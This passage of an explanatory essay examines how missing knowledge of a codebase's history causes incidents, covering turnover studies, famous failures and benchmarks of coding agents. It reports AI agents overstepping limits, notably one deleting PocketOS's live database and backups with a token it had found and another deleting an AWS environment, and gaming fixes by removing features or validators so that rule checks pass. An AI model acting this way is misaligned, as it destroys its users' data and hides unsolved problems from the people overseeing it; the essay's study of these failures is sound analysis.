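Mockus found that newcomers caused no extra defects, and the suggested explanation is that they had only simple tasks. If that is right, their unfamiliarity was still a risk, but their employers had limited the damage it could do.

Managers set part of that limit by choosing newcomers' tasks, and the rest came from newcomers' own slowness. In 2010, an engineer in their first week could not have rewritten the shop's retry code in a morning. They would have spent days reading it and asking questions, and someone might have mentioned the bank. A coding agent removes most of that delay, and it may never prompt the engineer to ask a colleague anything. Managers can still give newcomers simple tasks, but the surge staffing that Anthropic predicts would put people new to a codebase straight onto its demanding work.

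AI assistance therefore probably removes much of the protection that simple first tasks used to give. This is an inference, because the turnover studies all predate coding agents. It also assumes that newcomers at Avaya caused few defects because their tasks were simple, which is a guess. They might instead have changed very little, or colleagues might have checked their work closely. A company that kept up the close checking would keep that protection. Where someone recorded the reason for a constraint, a newcomer whose agent searches the history could be safer than Mockus's newcomers were.

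### Estimating what a departure costs

In 2016, Rigby, Zhu, Donadelli and Mockus proposed a way to estimate how much knowledge a company stands to lose when developers leave. They adapted it from banking, where "value at risk" is a loss that a bank expects to exceed only rarely, for example on one day in twenty. Their version, "knowledge at risk", measures the loss in source files left without their developers instead of in money. *Quantifying and mitigating turnover-induced knowledge loss* (Wilson, 2021) reviewed the method.

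Suppose that in 19 of the shop's last 20 quarters, departures left no more than 40 files without anyone who had worked on them. In the other quarter, three engineers left together, and the number was 260. The shop's knowledge at risk, at the level of one quarter in twenty, is 40 files, and it would still be 40 if the worst quarter had left 2,600 files that way. Banks had the same problem before the crash of 2008, when their models underestimated the risk of large losses. Rigby and his colleagues therefore added a second measure, "expected shortfall", which averages the losses in the rare quarters that exceed the limit and is 260 files for the shop.

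The study applied these measures to Avaya and Chrome. The projects' histories showed that they were susceptible to losses more than three times the expected size, and simulations based on those histories raised the figure to more than five times. But the study also found that simple estimates of a project's "truck factor", roughly how many people it would have to lose before work stalled, exaggerate the danger.

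At Avaya, 81 percent of the developers who took over abandoned files had at least a year of experience. At Chrome, 54 percent did, and newcomers in their first quarter took over only 16 percent of the files. As with simple first tasks, the companies seem to have kept newcomers away from the code that was hardest to understand. An agent makes it much easier to give an abandoned component to whoever is free.

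Wilson questioned how accurately changes to files show who knows what, though he had no better measure. A colleague who once renamed something in the payment file would count as knowing the file, so the measure would show no loss of knowledge when the engineer who dealt with the bank left.

### Learning code by reviewing it

People also learn a system by reading other people's changes to it, which commit counts don't measure. Thongtanunam, McIntosh and colleagues (2016), in *Revisiting Code Ownership and its Relationship with Software Quality*, added reviewing to the measure of ownership. They studied six releases of two large open-source systems, Qt (a toolkit for building applications) and OpenStack (which runs cloud services). For each change to a module, they divided the review credit among the people who had commented. They counted anyone with more than 5 percent of a module's review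 credit as a major reviewer.

Suppose one of the payment component's four minor contributors, Dana, also reviewed 30 of the 100 commits, each time with one other person. She gets half the credit for each, which comes to 15 percent. Her commits alone suggest she has had little involvement with the component, but she has read nearly a third of her colleagues' changes.

Between 13 and 58 percent of the developers who had written little of a module's code had reviewed much of it, with the higher figures in Qt and the lower ones in OpenStack. Modules without defects after release tended to have a larger share of these developers, while defective modules had a larger share of people who had neither written nor reviewed much of the code. In five of the six releases, the latter share still helped to explain which modules had defects after the researchers adjusted for a module's size, how much it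 had changed and how the changes were spread over its files.

This looks like better evidence that knowledge matters, because it separates minor contributors who have read a lot of the code from those who have not. But the share of inexperienced people rose and fell so closely with the number of contributors that Thongtanunam and colleagues had to drop the latter from their model, so their result could still partly reflect how many people a module attracts. It is at least consistent with the expectation that a reviewer who has followed two years of changes to the payment code is more likely to recognise the two-second wait than someone who has never opened the file.

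### What people retain when AI does the reading

A developer who gives a task to an agent may not read the old code or the new code carefully. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a randomized trial that tested for some of the harm this may cause. Participants were randomly assigned to use AI or not, so difficult tasks or weaker programmers could not be systematically concentrated in one group, as they can be in studies of commit histories.

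According to InfoQ (2026), the trial had 52 participants, mostly junior engineers who had used Python every week for at least a year. None of them knew Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. They used it to complete two coding tasks, half of them with an AI assistant and half without. They then took a quiz on understanding the library's concepts, reading code that used it and finding faults in such code.

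The AI group averaged 50 percent on the quiz and the other group 67 percent, according to Anthropic's account of the trial, as reported in *AI Coding Assistants May Hinder Skill Development* (2026). The gap is 17 percentage points, so the AI group scored about a quarter lower, though news reports described it as a 17 percent drop. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), a later paper on how programmers practise, reports an effect of 0.74 standard deviations. If the scores followed a bell curve, about three-quarters of those who worked without AI did better than the average AI user. A gap that large would arise by chance about once in a hundred such trials.

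The two groups differed most on questions about finding faults. This gap is worrying because someone who supervises an agent needs to notice when its code is wrong. The AI users did not save much time. Engineer's Codex reports median times of about 19.5 minutes with AI and 23 without, a difference that could be due to chance.

Scores seem to have depended heavily on how participants used the assistant. InfoQ reports that those who asked it conceptual questions scored 65 percent or more, about as well as the group without AI, while those who had it write the code scored below 40 percent. This comparison is much weaker than the one between the randomized groups, because participants chose how to use the assistant, and those who asked about concepts may have been more curious or more skilled to begin with.

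Goedecke, in *How does AI impact skill formation?*, objected that people were treating the trial as proof that AI makes programmers slower and less intelligent. The trial tested 52 people on short tasks, quizzed them soon afterwards, and did not measure whether anyone's code later failed. The tasks also used Trio, a public library with documentation, rather than a system with unrecorded constraints. The trial supports the narrower conclusion that people can produce working code with AI and, within the same hour, understand it less well than people who wrote it themselves. An engineer who changes the payment code this way and then moves to another project can explain little about it to the next person who asks.

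*Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience*, a survey from November 2026, suggests that something similar happens in ordinary work. Developers compared programming with and without AI on 26 points and reported clear differences on 12. They said that with AI they more often lost track of what their code was supposed to do. They also said they spent less time searching documentation and forums, stepping through code to see how it runs, talking problems over with peers and reviewing pull requests. They reported practically no change in finding and fixing bugs.

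The developers reported their own impressions, and nobody tested what they understood. But the drop in talking with peers matches the account of the Anthropic employee who took most questions to Claude. Newcomers who talk with peers less have fewer chances to hear about something like the bank's double charges.

If Amira has an agent write her 62 commits and reads few of them closely, she will still rank as the payment component's main owner under the ownership measures, which are based on the commit history. When a colleague asks her about the two-second wait, she may ask the agent and pass on its answer.

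## How a missing reason becomes an incident

Commit histories and bug counts show little about what the person making a change knew. Investigations of single incidents can show more, because investigators go back through the code, emails and test plans. An AI tool played some part in three of the seven incidents below, and the other four had no reported connection with AI. For each incident, the useful questions are what somebody needed to know, who knew it, where it was written down, and why the checks did not catch the mistake.

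### Two identical lines in OpenSSL

Many programs use the OpenSSL library to encrypt their traffic. Debian, a free operating system built on Linux, distributes its own slightly altered copy. In April 2006 a user filed a Debian bug report, *valgrind-clean the RNG*, about warnings from Valgrind, a tool that looks for memory errors. The warnings concerned OpenSSL's random number generator, which keeps a pool of unpredictable data and makes encryption keys from it.

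Kurt Roeckx, who maintained Debian's copy, traced the warnings to two identical lines in one file. Each mixed the contents of a buffer, a stretch of memory, into the pool, and Valgrind flagged the lines because the buffer could contain leftover data that the program had never set. *Debian vulnerability has widespread effects* (Edge, 2008) explains that the two lines did very different jobs. The first was in the function that added new random data to the pool. The second added whatever happened to be in a buffer that the program was about to fill with output, and the generator did not need that line.

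Roeckx had some reason to think that neither line mattered. OpenSSL's developers had already made the second line optional, with the comment "purify complains", which refers to Purify, a commercial tool similar to Valgrind. Cox (2008) argued in *Lessons from the Debian/OpenSSL Fiasco* that this made the first line seem unnecessary too.

Roeckx knew that he did not understand the code, so on 1 May 2006 he posted both lines to the openssl-dev mailing list and proposed removing them, adding that he had "no idea what effect this really has" on the generator. Someone with an openssl.org address answered, "If it helps with debugging, I'm in favor of removing them." A second person also favoured removing them and mentioned that OpenSSL's existing option for Purify already stopped the warnings, but neither person said what the first line did.

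Crispin F. (2003) had explained OpenSSL's use of leftover memory on Valgrind's mailing list three years earlier. A comment elsewhere in the code said to use the whole buffer, but OpenSSL's Ben Laurie admitted that it "didn't really explain why" (Laurie (2008), in *The perils of security tools*). Roeckx had understood that OpenSSL used leftover memory, since his message described the leftover data and questioned how much it contributed. He had missed that the first line also carried the good random data. He could have learned that by checking which functions used the line and what they passed to it.

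He never sent the finished change to OpenSSL. Laurie later objected that openssl-dev had been the wrong mailing list. But Edge (2008), in *Debian, OpenSSL, and a lack of cooperation*, pointed out that OpenSSL's website described it as the list for discussing the library's development, and that the address Laurie preferred appeared nowhere in the documentation. Cox thought that an OpenSSL developer who saw the two versions of the file side by side would probably have noticed the mistake.

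Ordinary tests would not have helped much. With the first line gone, almost the only thing that varied between runs was the number the operating system gives each running program, which left 32,767 possible keys of any given type and size. Each stream of output still looked random on its own, but two strangers had a good chance of getting the same stream, and Cox could not think of a plausible test that would have revealed this. The developer Luciano Bello found the fault, apparently by accident, when he needed many prime numbers and kept getting repeats.

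In *New openssl packages fix predictable random number generator*, Weimer (2008) dated the first vulnerable version to 17 September 2006. Debian published his warning on 13 May 2008 and told users to replace every key that OpenSSL had made on Debian systems in the twenty months between those dates. Some keys made elsewhere were also unsafe if they had been used on an affected machine.

### The function that Ariane 5 did not need

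Unlike Roeckx, who removed code that mattered, engineers on the European rocket Ariane 5 kept code that no longer served a purpose. The rocket broke up about 40 seconds into its first flight, on 4 June 1996. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traced the loss to the inertial reference system, which measures the rocket's attitude and movement.

That system came almost unchanged from Ariane 4. Part of its software aligned the instruments before launch and then kept running for most of the first minute of flight. On Ariane 4, this let controllers restart a countdown halted in its last seconds without waiting 45 minutes or more for a new alignment, and they had done so once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence, so this reason no longer applied, but the project kept the function "for commonality reasons". The Board presumed that engineers had thought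 it unwise to change software that worked.

About 37 seconds after ignition, the function tried to store a number related to the rocket's horizontal speed in a format whose largest value is 32,767. The number was too big because Ariane 5 gains horizontal speed much faster than Ariane 4 did. The unit's computer shut itself down, as its specification required after any error. The backup unit ran the same software and had shut down a moment earlier. The main computer then treated the failed unit's diagnostic output as flight data and swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go.

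The engineers knew that such conversions could fail, and they had found seven variables at risk. They protected four and left the other three, including this one, unprotected to limit the load on the computer. They reasoned that physical limits or a large safety margin would keep those three values small. Partners at several levels of the project agreed to this decision. But the source code did not mention the justification, and the Board thought that the volume of other documents had hidden the assumption from outside reviewers. The partners had also agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's specification, so nobody asked the supplier to show that the unit could cope with it.

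The unit passed rigorous tests of its ability to withstand its physical environment. But when engineers simulated a complete flight, they used a software substitute that did not have the fault, much as the online shop's simulated bank does not charge anyone twice. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board found that the project had originally planned to include the real units in these simulations but reversed that decision in 1992. A ground test of the real unit with artificial signals matching Ariane 5's flight would have exposed the fault.

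Leaving the old code alone was a mistake because the rocket around it had changed, though it looked like the cautious choice and nobody had made a careless edit. The first recommendation in ESA's *The Inquiry Board's Recommendations* is to switch off the alignment function after lift-off and, more generally, to run no software in flight unless the flight needs it.

### Old code on the eighth server

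The American stockbroker Knight Capital also kept code it no longer used. On 1 August 2012 that code cost the company more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. The fullest public record is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets. Knight neither admitted nor denied the order's findings.

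Knight's order router filled each customer's order by sending smaller orders to the exchanges. Power Peg, an old function in the router, used a counter to stop sending these once the customer's order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005 engineers moved the counter to an earlier point in the router's code and did not retest Power Peg. From then on, if anyone had started Power Peg, it would have kept sending orders after the customer's order was complete.

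In 2012 Knight wrote new code so that its customers could take part in a New York Stock Exchange programme. The code was meant to replace Power Peg and reused its flag, a yes-or-no setting on each order. A technician copied the code to seven servers but missed the eighth, and Knight did not require a second person to check. When the programme opened on 1 August, the seven updated servers handled their orders correctly. The eighth server still had the old code, so the flag started Power Peg, which turned 212 customer orders into more than four million trades.

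Knight had installed the code on a few servers at a time over several days, which is the usual first step of a staged release. This probably offered little protection, because orders were unlikely to carry the flag before the exchange's programme began on 1 August.

The people who wrote the new code knew that Power Peg existed, since they intended to delete it, but it is much less clear whether anyone in 2012 remembered the counter. If the counter had still worked, Power Peg would presumably have filled each order and stopped, and the mistake would have been embarrassing for Knight but not ruinous. Even an engineer who knew the router's entire history, however, could have missed a server. The SEC concluded that a retest in 2005 could have found the problem, and that a simple second check of the servers in 2012 could have prevented the incident.

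The forgotten history may have caused the most damage during the response. While the bad orders were going out, staff removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly. Those servers still had Power Peg, so the flag now started it there too. Going back to the previous version is normally a sensible reaction to a bad release, but seeing the danger in this case required remembering what the flag had meant before. The SEC did not report what the engineers believed when they decided to remove the new code.

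### An assumption in someone else's query

On 18 November 2025, many websites showed error pages for about three hours because of a fault at Cloudflare, a company that carries and protects their traffic. Cloudflare's chief executive published a detailed account the same day, *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* (Prince, 2025).

Engineers were improving security in one of the company's databases. Users already had access to certain underlying tables, but those tables did not appear when users listed the database's contents. At 11:05 the engineers made that access explicit, and the tables began to appear in the list.

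A separate program queried the same database every five minutes for a list of columns. It turned the list into a file of traits that Cloudflare's software uses to detect bots, or automated visitors. The query named a table but not its database, which made no difference while users could see only one database. Once they could see more than one, the list contained duplicates, and the file grew from about 60 traits to more than 200. To run faster, the software that handles web traffic had set aside memory for at most 200 traits. It could not handle a longer file, so it crashed.

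Prince attributed this to "assumptions made in the past" about what the query would return. He did not say who had made them or whether anyone still remembered them. Anyone reading the query could see that it did not name a database, but the people changing the permissions would have had to think to look for it in software that did an unrelated job. This is a real case of the problem in the shop example, where the finance program depends on an odd date format without the payment team's knowledge.

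The engineers introduced the change gradually, which made the fault harder to diagnose. Only the updated parts of the database produced the bad file, so every five minutes the network might recover or fail again. Staff at first suspected an attack. Their suspicion grew when Cloudflare's status page, which runs on another company's equipment, went down at the same time by coincidence. Most traffic was flowing again by 14:30, after engineers restored an older copy of the file.

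Prince listed repairs that Cloudflare planned, such as checking the files its own systems generate as strictly as files from customers and adding more switches for turning a feature off across the whole network. These measures reduce the harm from a broken assumption even when nobody knows the assumption exists. None of the listed repairs involves writing down more about old queries.

### The two disputes at Amazon

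The public record is much thinner for incidents that involve AI. In early 2026 the Financial Times reported that Amazon's AI tools had caused at least two outages at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud business. According to GeekWire's summary, four sources told the newspaper about a 13-hour interruption in mid-December 2025. They said engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes, and that it had chosen to "delete and recreate the environment". A senior AWS employee called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

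Amazon blamed user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or with a person working by hand. It said the interruption affected only Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they spend, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer had enquired about it. A spokesperson told The Stack that the engineer was using a role "with broader permissions than expected" and that Kiro asks for authorisation by default. Amazon also called the report of a second AWS outage entirely false. A spokesperson later told GeekWire that the other event had happened elsewhere in Amazon.

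The two accounts of the December incident are compatible, because an agent can choose a destructive plan and excessive permissions can then let it carry the plan out. In its published reply, Amazon disputed that AI was the cause but not that Kiro had deleted the environment. Its comparison with other tools is fair as far as permissions go, but it doesn't show whether an engineer with the same access would have been as likely to delete everything and start again. Neither side described any fact about the system's past that Kiro or the engineer lacked, so the incident is poor evidence about missing history. After the incident, Amazon made peer review mandatory for access to production, the live systems that customers use.

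The second dispute is more relevant. In March 2026 Amazon's shopping site had four serious incidents in one week, including a six-hour outage in which customers could not check out or see prices. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) describes what the Financial Times and CNBC learned from internal documents. An early version of one document listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a run of incidents going back months. Somebody deleted the phrase before the meeting the document was written for. According to CNBC, the executive in charge told staff that safeguards for generative AI were not yet fully established and announced "controlled friction" for changes to the site's most important parts.

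Amazon replied that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that none involved code written by AI. In that incident, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that a tool "inferred from an outdated internal wiki". Amazon still said that "the cause was unrelated to AI", and blamed its systems for letting one team's mistake spread further than it should have. It also denied introducing new approval requirements for engineers who use AI. That denial could be true despite the "controlled friction" if the friction applied to every change to critical code, whether or not the engineer had used AI.

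Amazon's claim that the cause was unrelated to AI is hard to accept, because the engineer was acting on an AI tool's advice. A person could have misread the same wiki, which may be what Amazon means. But an engineer who reads an old page directly may notice its date or a reference to a system that no longer exists, and a tool that gives only its conclusion hides those clues. A colleague who had recently worked on the system might also have known that the page was out of date. The knowledge was in writing here, and the engineer only needed to know whether it still applied.

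Amazon has not published what the advice was, how long the page had been wrong, or whether this was the incident that lasted six hours. Measuring how often AI tools pass on outdated documents would require experiments, because one case cannot show it.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS is a small company that makes software car rental businesses use to manage bookings. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, its founder, Crane, reports that in April 2026 an agent in the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's live database and the backups stored with it. The agent did this in nine seconds, with one request to Railway, the company that hosted the data.

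The agent hit a credential mismatch, roughly a login that did not work, and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database"* adds that the agent used an access token it had found, and that PocketOS had not realised the token allowed deletions. 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* quotes Crane's complaint that Railway required no confirmation and did nothing to confine such a request to a test system. Mallett's *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (2026) reports that the outage lasted 30 hours and that the company recovered its data two days later.

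The agent needed to know what was on the volume. People at PocketOS knew they had a live database, and asking them would probably have saved it. But neither the agent nor its owners knew how much the token permitted.

When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote what he called a confession, listing the safety rules it had broken and admitting that it should have asked first. The Verge advised caution about details that came from the chatbot itself. A language model writes such an explanation after the fact, and it may not match what led to the deletion. Crane was also a customer with a grievance against both Cursor and Railway. The more useful parts of his account are the deletion and the missing confirmation step, which do not depend on the agent's word.

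### Missing knowledge and excessive permissions

To help separate the causes, the table gives the likely result of each incident under two hypothetical changes. In the first, the person or agent has the same access but knows the missing fact. In the second, they still don't know it but have only the access the task requires.

| Incident | Knowledge that would have prevented it | Where someone could have found it | Would narrower permissions have prevented it? |
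|---|---|---|---|
| OpenSSL, 2006 | The first line carried the good random data | In the code, by following what used the line | No, the maintainer's job was to change the package |
| Ariane 5, 1996 | The new rocket's speed was too high for the old software | In trajectory data that the unit's specification omitted | No |
| Knight Capital, 2012 | One server still had Power Peg, and its counter no longer worked | On the server, and by testing the old function | No, though an automatic limit on orders would have cut the loss |
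| Cloudflare, 2025 | A query relied on some tables staying hidden | In the query, which was part of another system | No |
| AWS Cost Explorer, 2025 | Neither side mentioned any | Unknown | Yes, on Amazon's account |
| Amazon's shopping site, 2026 | The wiki was out of date | Unknown | Unclear |
| PocketOS, 2026 | The volume held live data and its backups | By asking, or by inspecting the volume | Yes |

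Ariane 5 and Cloudflare are the clearest cases of missing history. In both, people relied on an assumption that was sound when they made it but became false when the system changed. At Knight, history explains why a missed server was so expensive but not why the technician missed it. The OpenSSL case is different because everything Roeckx needed was in the current code. An agent that traced every use of the line could well have stopped him without access to the project's history.

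Of the three incidents that involved AI, only the one on Amazon's shopping site clearly resulted from a lack of knowledge about a system, and Amazon has published very little about it. The other two were mainly permissions problems, although missing knowledge also contributed to the PocketOS incident. Either asking a question or using a token with fewer permissions would have saved the PocketOS database.

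Permissions are easier to fix than ignorance, because a company can restrict an agent's access without working out what the agent does not know. Restricting access would have done little in the four older cases, because the people involved were authorized to make their changes, and a rule strict enough to stop them would also have stopped their ordinary work.

The older cases also involved few newcomers. Knight's staff were working on their own company's router, and some of the best-informed engineers in Europe approved the software for Ariane 5. Each group knew little about one particular part of its system. A transient contributor would know little about many more parts, but we can't tell from these incidents how much more often that leads to a failure.

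### Hindsight and the choice of a cause

Roeckx did not know which of the two OpenSSL lines mattered, though anyone who reads about the incident today does. He saw two identical lines that had triggered the same kind of warning, and OpenSSL's developers had already made one of them optional. Investigators work backwards from the failure, so the decisive fact is more obvious to them than it was at the time.

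On the morning of Knight's failure, an internal system sent staff 97 emails containing the words "Power Peg disabled", starting an hour and a half before the market opened. The SEC treated them as a chance to find the fault in time. But Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and its staff generally did not read them. They are an obvious clue mainly to someone who already knows what Power Peg was about to do. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board was more generous than the SEC. It called the reviews a contributory factor, but acknowledged that they had caught thousands of other problems and that design errors of this sort are hard to see.

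Even a complete written record can leave doubt about what people meant. Cox had the full text of Roeckx's question and the replies, and took the replies as permission to change the software that Debian distributed. A reader objected that the developer might have approved the change only for debugging. Cox agreed that this reading was possible and said he had not noticed it. The lesson depends on which reading is right, since the experts either gave bad advice or answered a question that Roeckx had not meant to ask.

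Who writes a report also affects which cause it emphasises. The SEC was enforcing a rule that requires brokers to have adequate controls, and it found inadequate controls. Amazon sells Kiro, so it has an interest in calling an outage a permissions error. *The Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Le Lann, 1996) re-examined the inquiry's conclusions within months and presented the accident as a case study in system engineering. A missing fact, a missing test and an overly broad access role can all be necessary for the same failure, so choosing one as "the" cause is partly a decision about what to repair.

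Published cases probably also make missing reasons look easier to find than they are. In all four of the older cases, someone could have found the missing fact before the failure, but investigators can report only what they manage to recover. If the last person who knew a reason had left and no record survived, the postmortem might describe an unexplained timing fault and never mention lost knowledge.

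### Incidents that nobody publishes

Companies publish few of their incidents. The Stack noted that only about one AWS incident a year leads to a full public postmortem, although Amazon reviews many more internally. Published incidents tend to be large or embarrassing, and newspapers are currently particularly interested in failures involving AI. A small incident, such as a shop double-charging forty customers and quietly refunding them, would not appear in any collection.

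Some failures go unrecorded because nobody notices them. Debian's weak keys, for example, worked normally for their owners for twenty months. Near misses also go unrecorded, such as when a reviewer remembers the bank's quirk and asks a newcomer to put the two-second wait back. Those conversations would be the best evidence that knowing a system's history prevents failures, but they leave at most a comment on a pull request.

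A large set of postmortems, sorted by whether someone lacked a fact that others knew, would be better evidence than seven famous stories. No such set seems to be available, and it would be hard to produce. Even Prince's unusually open account does not show whether anyone at Cloudflare still knew about the assumption in the query.

Even a reliable share of incidents would not measure the danger without a count of the changes that went well. Suppose the online shop makes 10,000 changes in a year and has ten incidents, six of them caused by people who did not know the history of the code they were changing. The postmortems would be the same whether such people made 6,000 of the changes or 1,000. In the first case, they caused one incident per thousand changes, the same rate as their better-informed colleagues, who caused four in 4,000. In the second, they caused six per thousand, more than thirteen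 times their colleagues' rate.

*AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reported a survey of 300 senior engineering leaders at large American and British companies with complex, critical software. Of these leaders, 81 percent said their organisation had suffered an incident or outage linked to AI coding tools in the previous six months. Undo, which carried out the research, sells debugging tools, so it benefits if people believe that AI creates bugs.

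Even if the figure is accurate, it may be a poor measure of risk because it counts companies rather than changes. If only one in 6,000 AI-assisted changes caused an incident, and the incidents were independent, a company that made 10,000 such changes in six months would have about an 81 percent chance of at least one incident. The survey also doesn't compare these incidents with those linked to code that people wrote unaided, and large companies had plenty of those before AI.

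Another figure from Undo's survey is senior leaders' estimate that 35 percent of AI-generated code reaches production before engineers fully understand it. A share that high would be worrying, but the leaders could only estimate it accurately if they knew both which code came from AI and how well their engineers understood it.

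## How coding agents behave when a constraint is not written down

Researchers can give an agent the same task many times, with a constraint that they know but the agent may not, and record how often the agent breaks the constraint. Unlike postmortems, these experiments include the changes that went well along with the ones that went wrong.

Most benchmarks for coding agents do not check whether the agent respects unwritten constraints. In SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark, an agent receives an issue (a bug report or feature request) from a real open-source project and writes a patch (a set of edits) to resolve it. The patch counts as a success if it passes the project's tests. The newcomer who deletes the online shop's two-second wait would also succeed by that standard.

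### Constraints taken from old code reviews

In *Does Pass Rate Tell the Whole Story?*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for constraints in reviewers' discussions of earlier pull requests. In one example from Django, a framework for building websites, a developer fixed duplicate database results by calling distinct(). The tests passed and the maintainers accepted the change, but they later reverted it because it did not work properly with PostgreSQL, a common database. The issue stayed open for nearly ten years, until reviewers compared three solutions and chose a different one. When the researchers gave this issue to an agent running Google's Gemini 3 Pro, it passed every SWE-bench test using distinct(), the fix the project had already tried and rejected.

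Yu and colleagues used a language model to collect constraints from code review discussions. The model read six comments at a time and extracted each design suggestion with its reason. A program then located the code before and after the review, and a model judged whether the code's author had adopted the suggestion. Models merged suggestions about the same problem into one constraint, which lists the acceptable solutions and the conditions for each. Some of an issue's constraints came from the review of the pull request that resolved it, and others came from reviews of similar matters elsewhere in the project. Two people checked every match between a constraint and an issue. The resulting benchmark, SWE-Shield, has 1,787 constraints for 495 issues in six projects.

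Most of these constraints can't be turned into tests, so three language models vote on whether a patch satisfies a constraint, violates it or falls outside it. Human experts agreed with the models on 80.8 percent of a sample. Disagreement on nearly a fifth of the sample leaves a lot of doubt about the study's main result, which is a rate of violations.

The researchers tested seven combinations of agent and model, all using models from 2025. The agents passed the tests on 70 to 77 percent of the SWE-bench issues and on 13 to 43 percent of a harder set. Of the patches that passed, 35 to 53 percent also satisfied every constraint that applied to them, and only one combination exceeded half. Some of the remaining patches had no applicable constraints. Across all patches, 36 to 43 percent violated at least one constraint. Passing the tests was almost unrelated to satisfying the constraints.

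Yu and colleagues then showed the agents the constraints for each issue and asked them to revise their patches. The share of patches that violated a constraint fell from 37 to 31 percent for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 40 to 35 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but stayed above 30 percent for every model. All but one model also passed fewer tests after the revision.

The study has no comparable figure for people. The researchers found that some patches developers had accepted also broke relevant constraints. When a constraint came from the review of the fix itself, even an experienced contributor might have learned of it only from the reviewer. SWE-Shield is good evidence that tests miss much of what maintainers care about, but it doesn't show whether agents miss more than human newcomers do.

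### Checking a constraint by running the code

*SWE-Gate* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) replaced the voting models with tests. The researchers took constraints from real review comments, kept those that a program could check, and planted a bug in another project where the same constraint would make sense. Each of the 303 tasks has one test for the bug and another for the constraint. In one task, a program silently accepts a type of data it does not support. The repair must make it report an error, and the constraint is that the error message must name the type. For every task, the researchers also prepared one repair that passes only the bug test and one that passes both, which shows that a repair can fix the bug without meeting the constraint and that it is possible to do both.

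Four models attempted every task twice, once with the constraint in their instructions and once without it.

| Model | Fixed the bug, not told | Fixed the bug, told | Fixes that met the constraint, not told | Fixes that met the constraint, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 75.6% | 74.9% | 54.6% | 70.5% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 71.6% | 61.7% | 50.7% | 64.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 70.0% | 66.7% | 54.2% | 64.4% |
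| GPT-4o-mini | 15.8% | 9.2% | 20.8% | 46.4% |

The three stronger models met the constraint in about half of their successful fixes without being told about it. Some constraints are probably ordinary good practice, and the surrounding code may have hinted at others. Every model did better when told the constraint, but 221 of the 644 fixes the agents made after being told still broke it. Constraints that went beyond the reported fault, such as applying the same repair to related cases, were among the hardest to meet.

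These results support Yu and colleagues' main point with a firmer measure. They also suggest that a missing record is only part of the problem, since agents often failed to follow a constraint they could read. But the tasks are artificial. The constraints came from other projects, so an agent might have found nothing about them by searching the history of the code it was editing. Each model also had only one attempt per task in each condition, so the smaller differences in the table could be due to chance.

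### Deleting the feature along with the fault

An agent that notices a broken rule still has to fix the violation. Wynter (2026), in *Fixed or Deleted?*, wrote 25 small pull requests for ten open-source projects and planted 31 defects in them, mostly violations of project rules. Such a rule might forbid the code that stores data from using the code that serves web pages, or require every new command to come with a test. She asked three Claude models to review each pull request against the project's conventions and fix any problems. Each model worked on each pull request five times, for a total of 125 runs per model.

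When the defect was visible in the code, such as a renamed function whose callers had not been updated, the models repaired it in 14 or 15 of 15 runs. When the defect broke a rule about the project's structure, they repaired it in 5 to 19 of 45 runs. They also often removed a violation by deleting a file that the pull request had added, which removed the new feature too. Fable 5.1, the largest of the three models, did this in 44 runs, or 35 percent.

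Wynter then gave the agents findings from CodeAssure, a commercial checker. Each finding included the location of a violation and the goal of the repair. CodeAssure can also report when an agent has deleted a file that the pull request added, and she ran the experiment both with and without this check.

| Model | Feature removed, agent alone | Feature removed, findings without the deletion check | Feature removed, findings with the deletion check |
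|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 13 of 125 | 19 of 125 | 7 of 125 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 31 of 125 | 29 of 125 | 2 of 125 |
| Fable 5.1 | 44 of 125 | 17 of 125 | 0 of 125 |

With the findings and the deletion check, Fable's share of repairs that compiled and kept the feature rose from 45 to 93 percent. Wynter's company makes the checker, and someone had configured it with each project's rules, including rules against the kinds of violations she planted. The experiment therefore shows how well an agent repairs a violation that somebody points out, but provides little evidence about how to discover an unwritten rule. The deletion check also detects only deleted files. In two Python pull requests, some agents kept the file but deleted a validator, code that rejects bad data, because that was the easiest way to satisfy the rule.

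The deleted code was new in every case, so these results don't show that agents remove old safeguards, but the same habit of deleting code would be dangerous around one. If an agent is told to clear an error caused by the refund limit, it can do so by deleting the limit.

Five of Wynter's pull requests had no problems. Working alone, Sonnet and Fable changed the code in all 25 of their runs on these pull requests, and Fable removed the correct feature in five. The instruction to fix any problems may have led the agents to expect some. With the checker, which reported nothing, they did not change the code, but they had also been told to fix only the reported findings.

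### Copying faults from nearby code

Agents can also trust existing code too much. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) removed code from 20 places in real C and C++ projects where a memory bug had once occurred, then asked agents to rewrite it from a description of what it should do. Each project contained similar code elsewhere. The researchers tested two versions of each task, which differed only in whether that similar code had the necessary safety check, for instance that incoming data fits in the memory set aside for it.

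Sun and colleagues tested five models on C and C++ tasks for which similar code already existed. All five wrote secure code less often when that code was insecure, by 35.4 percentage points on average. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 91 to 42 percent. The average drop is probably not typical of everyday work, because the researchers chose the tasks for having similar code that an agent might copy. In a second experiment, agents wrote a new web application beside finished ones that it did not depend on. When the finished applications were insecure, the share of new applications that were both correct and secure was only 3.4 points lower than with no finished applications present.

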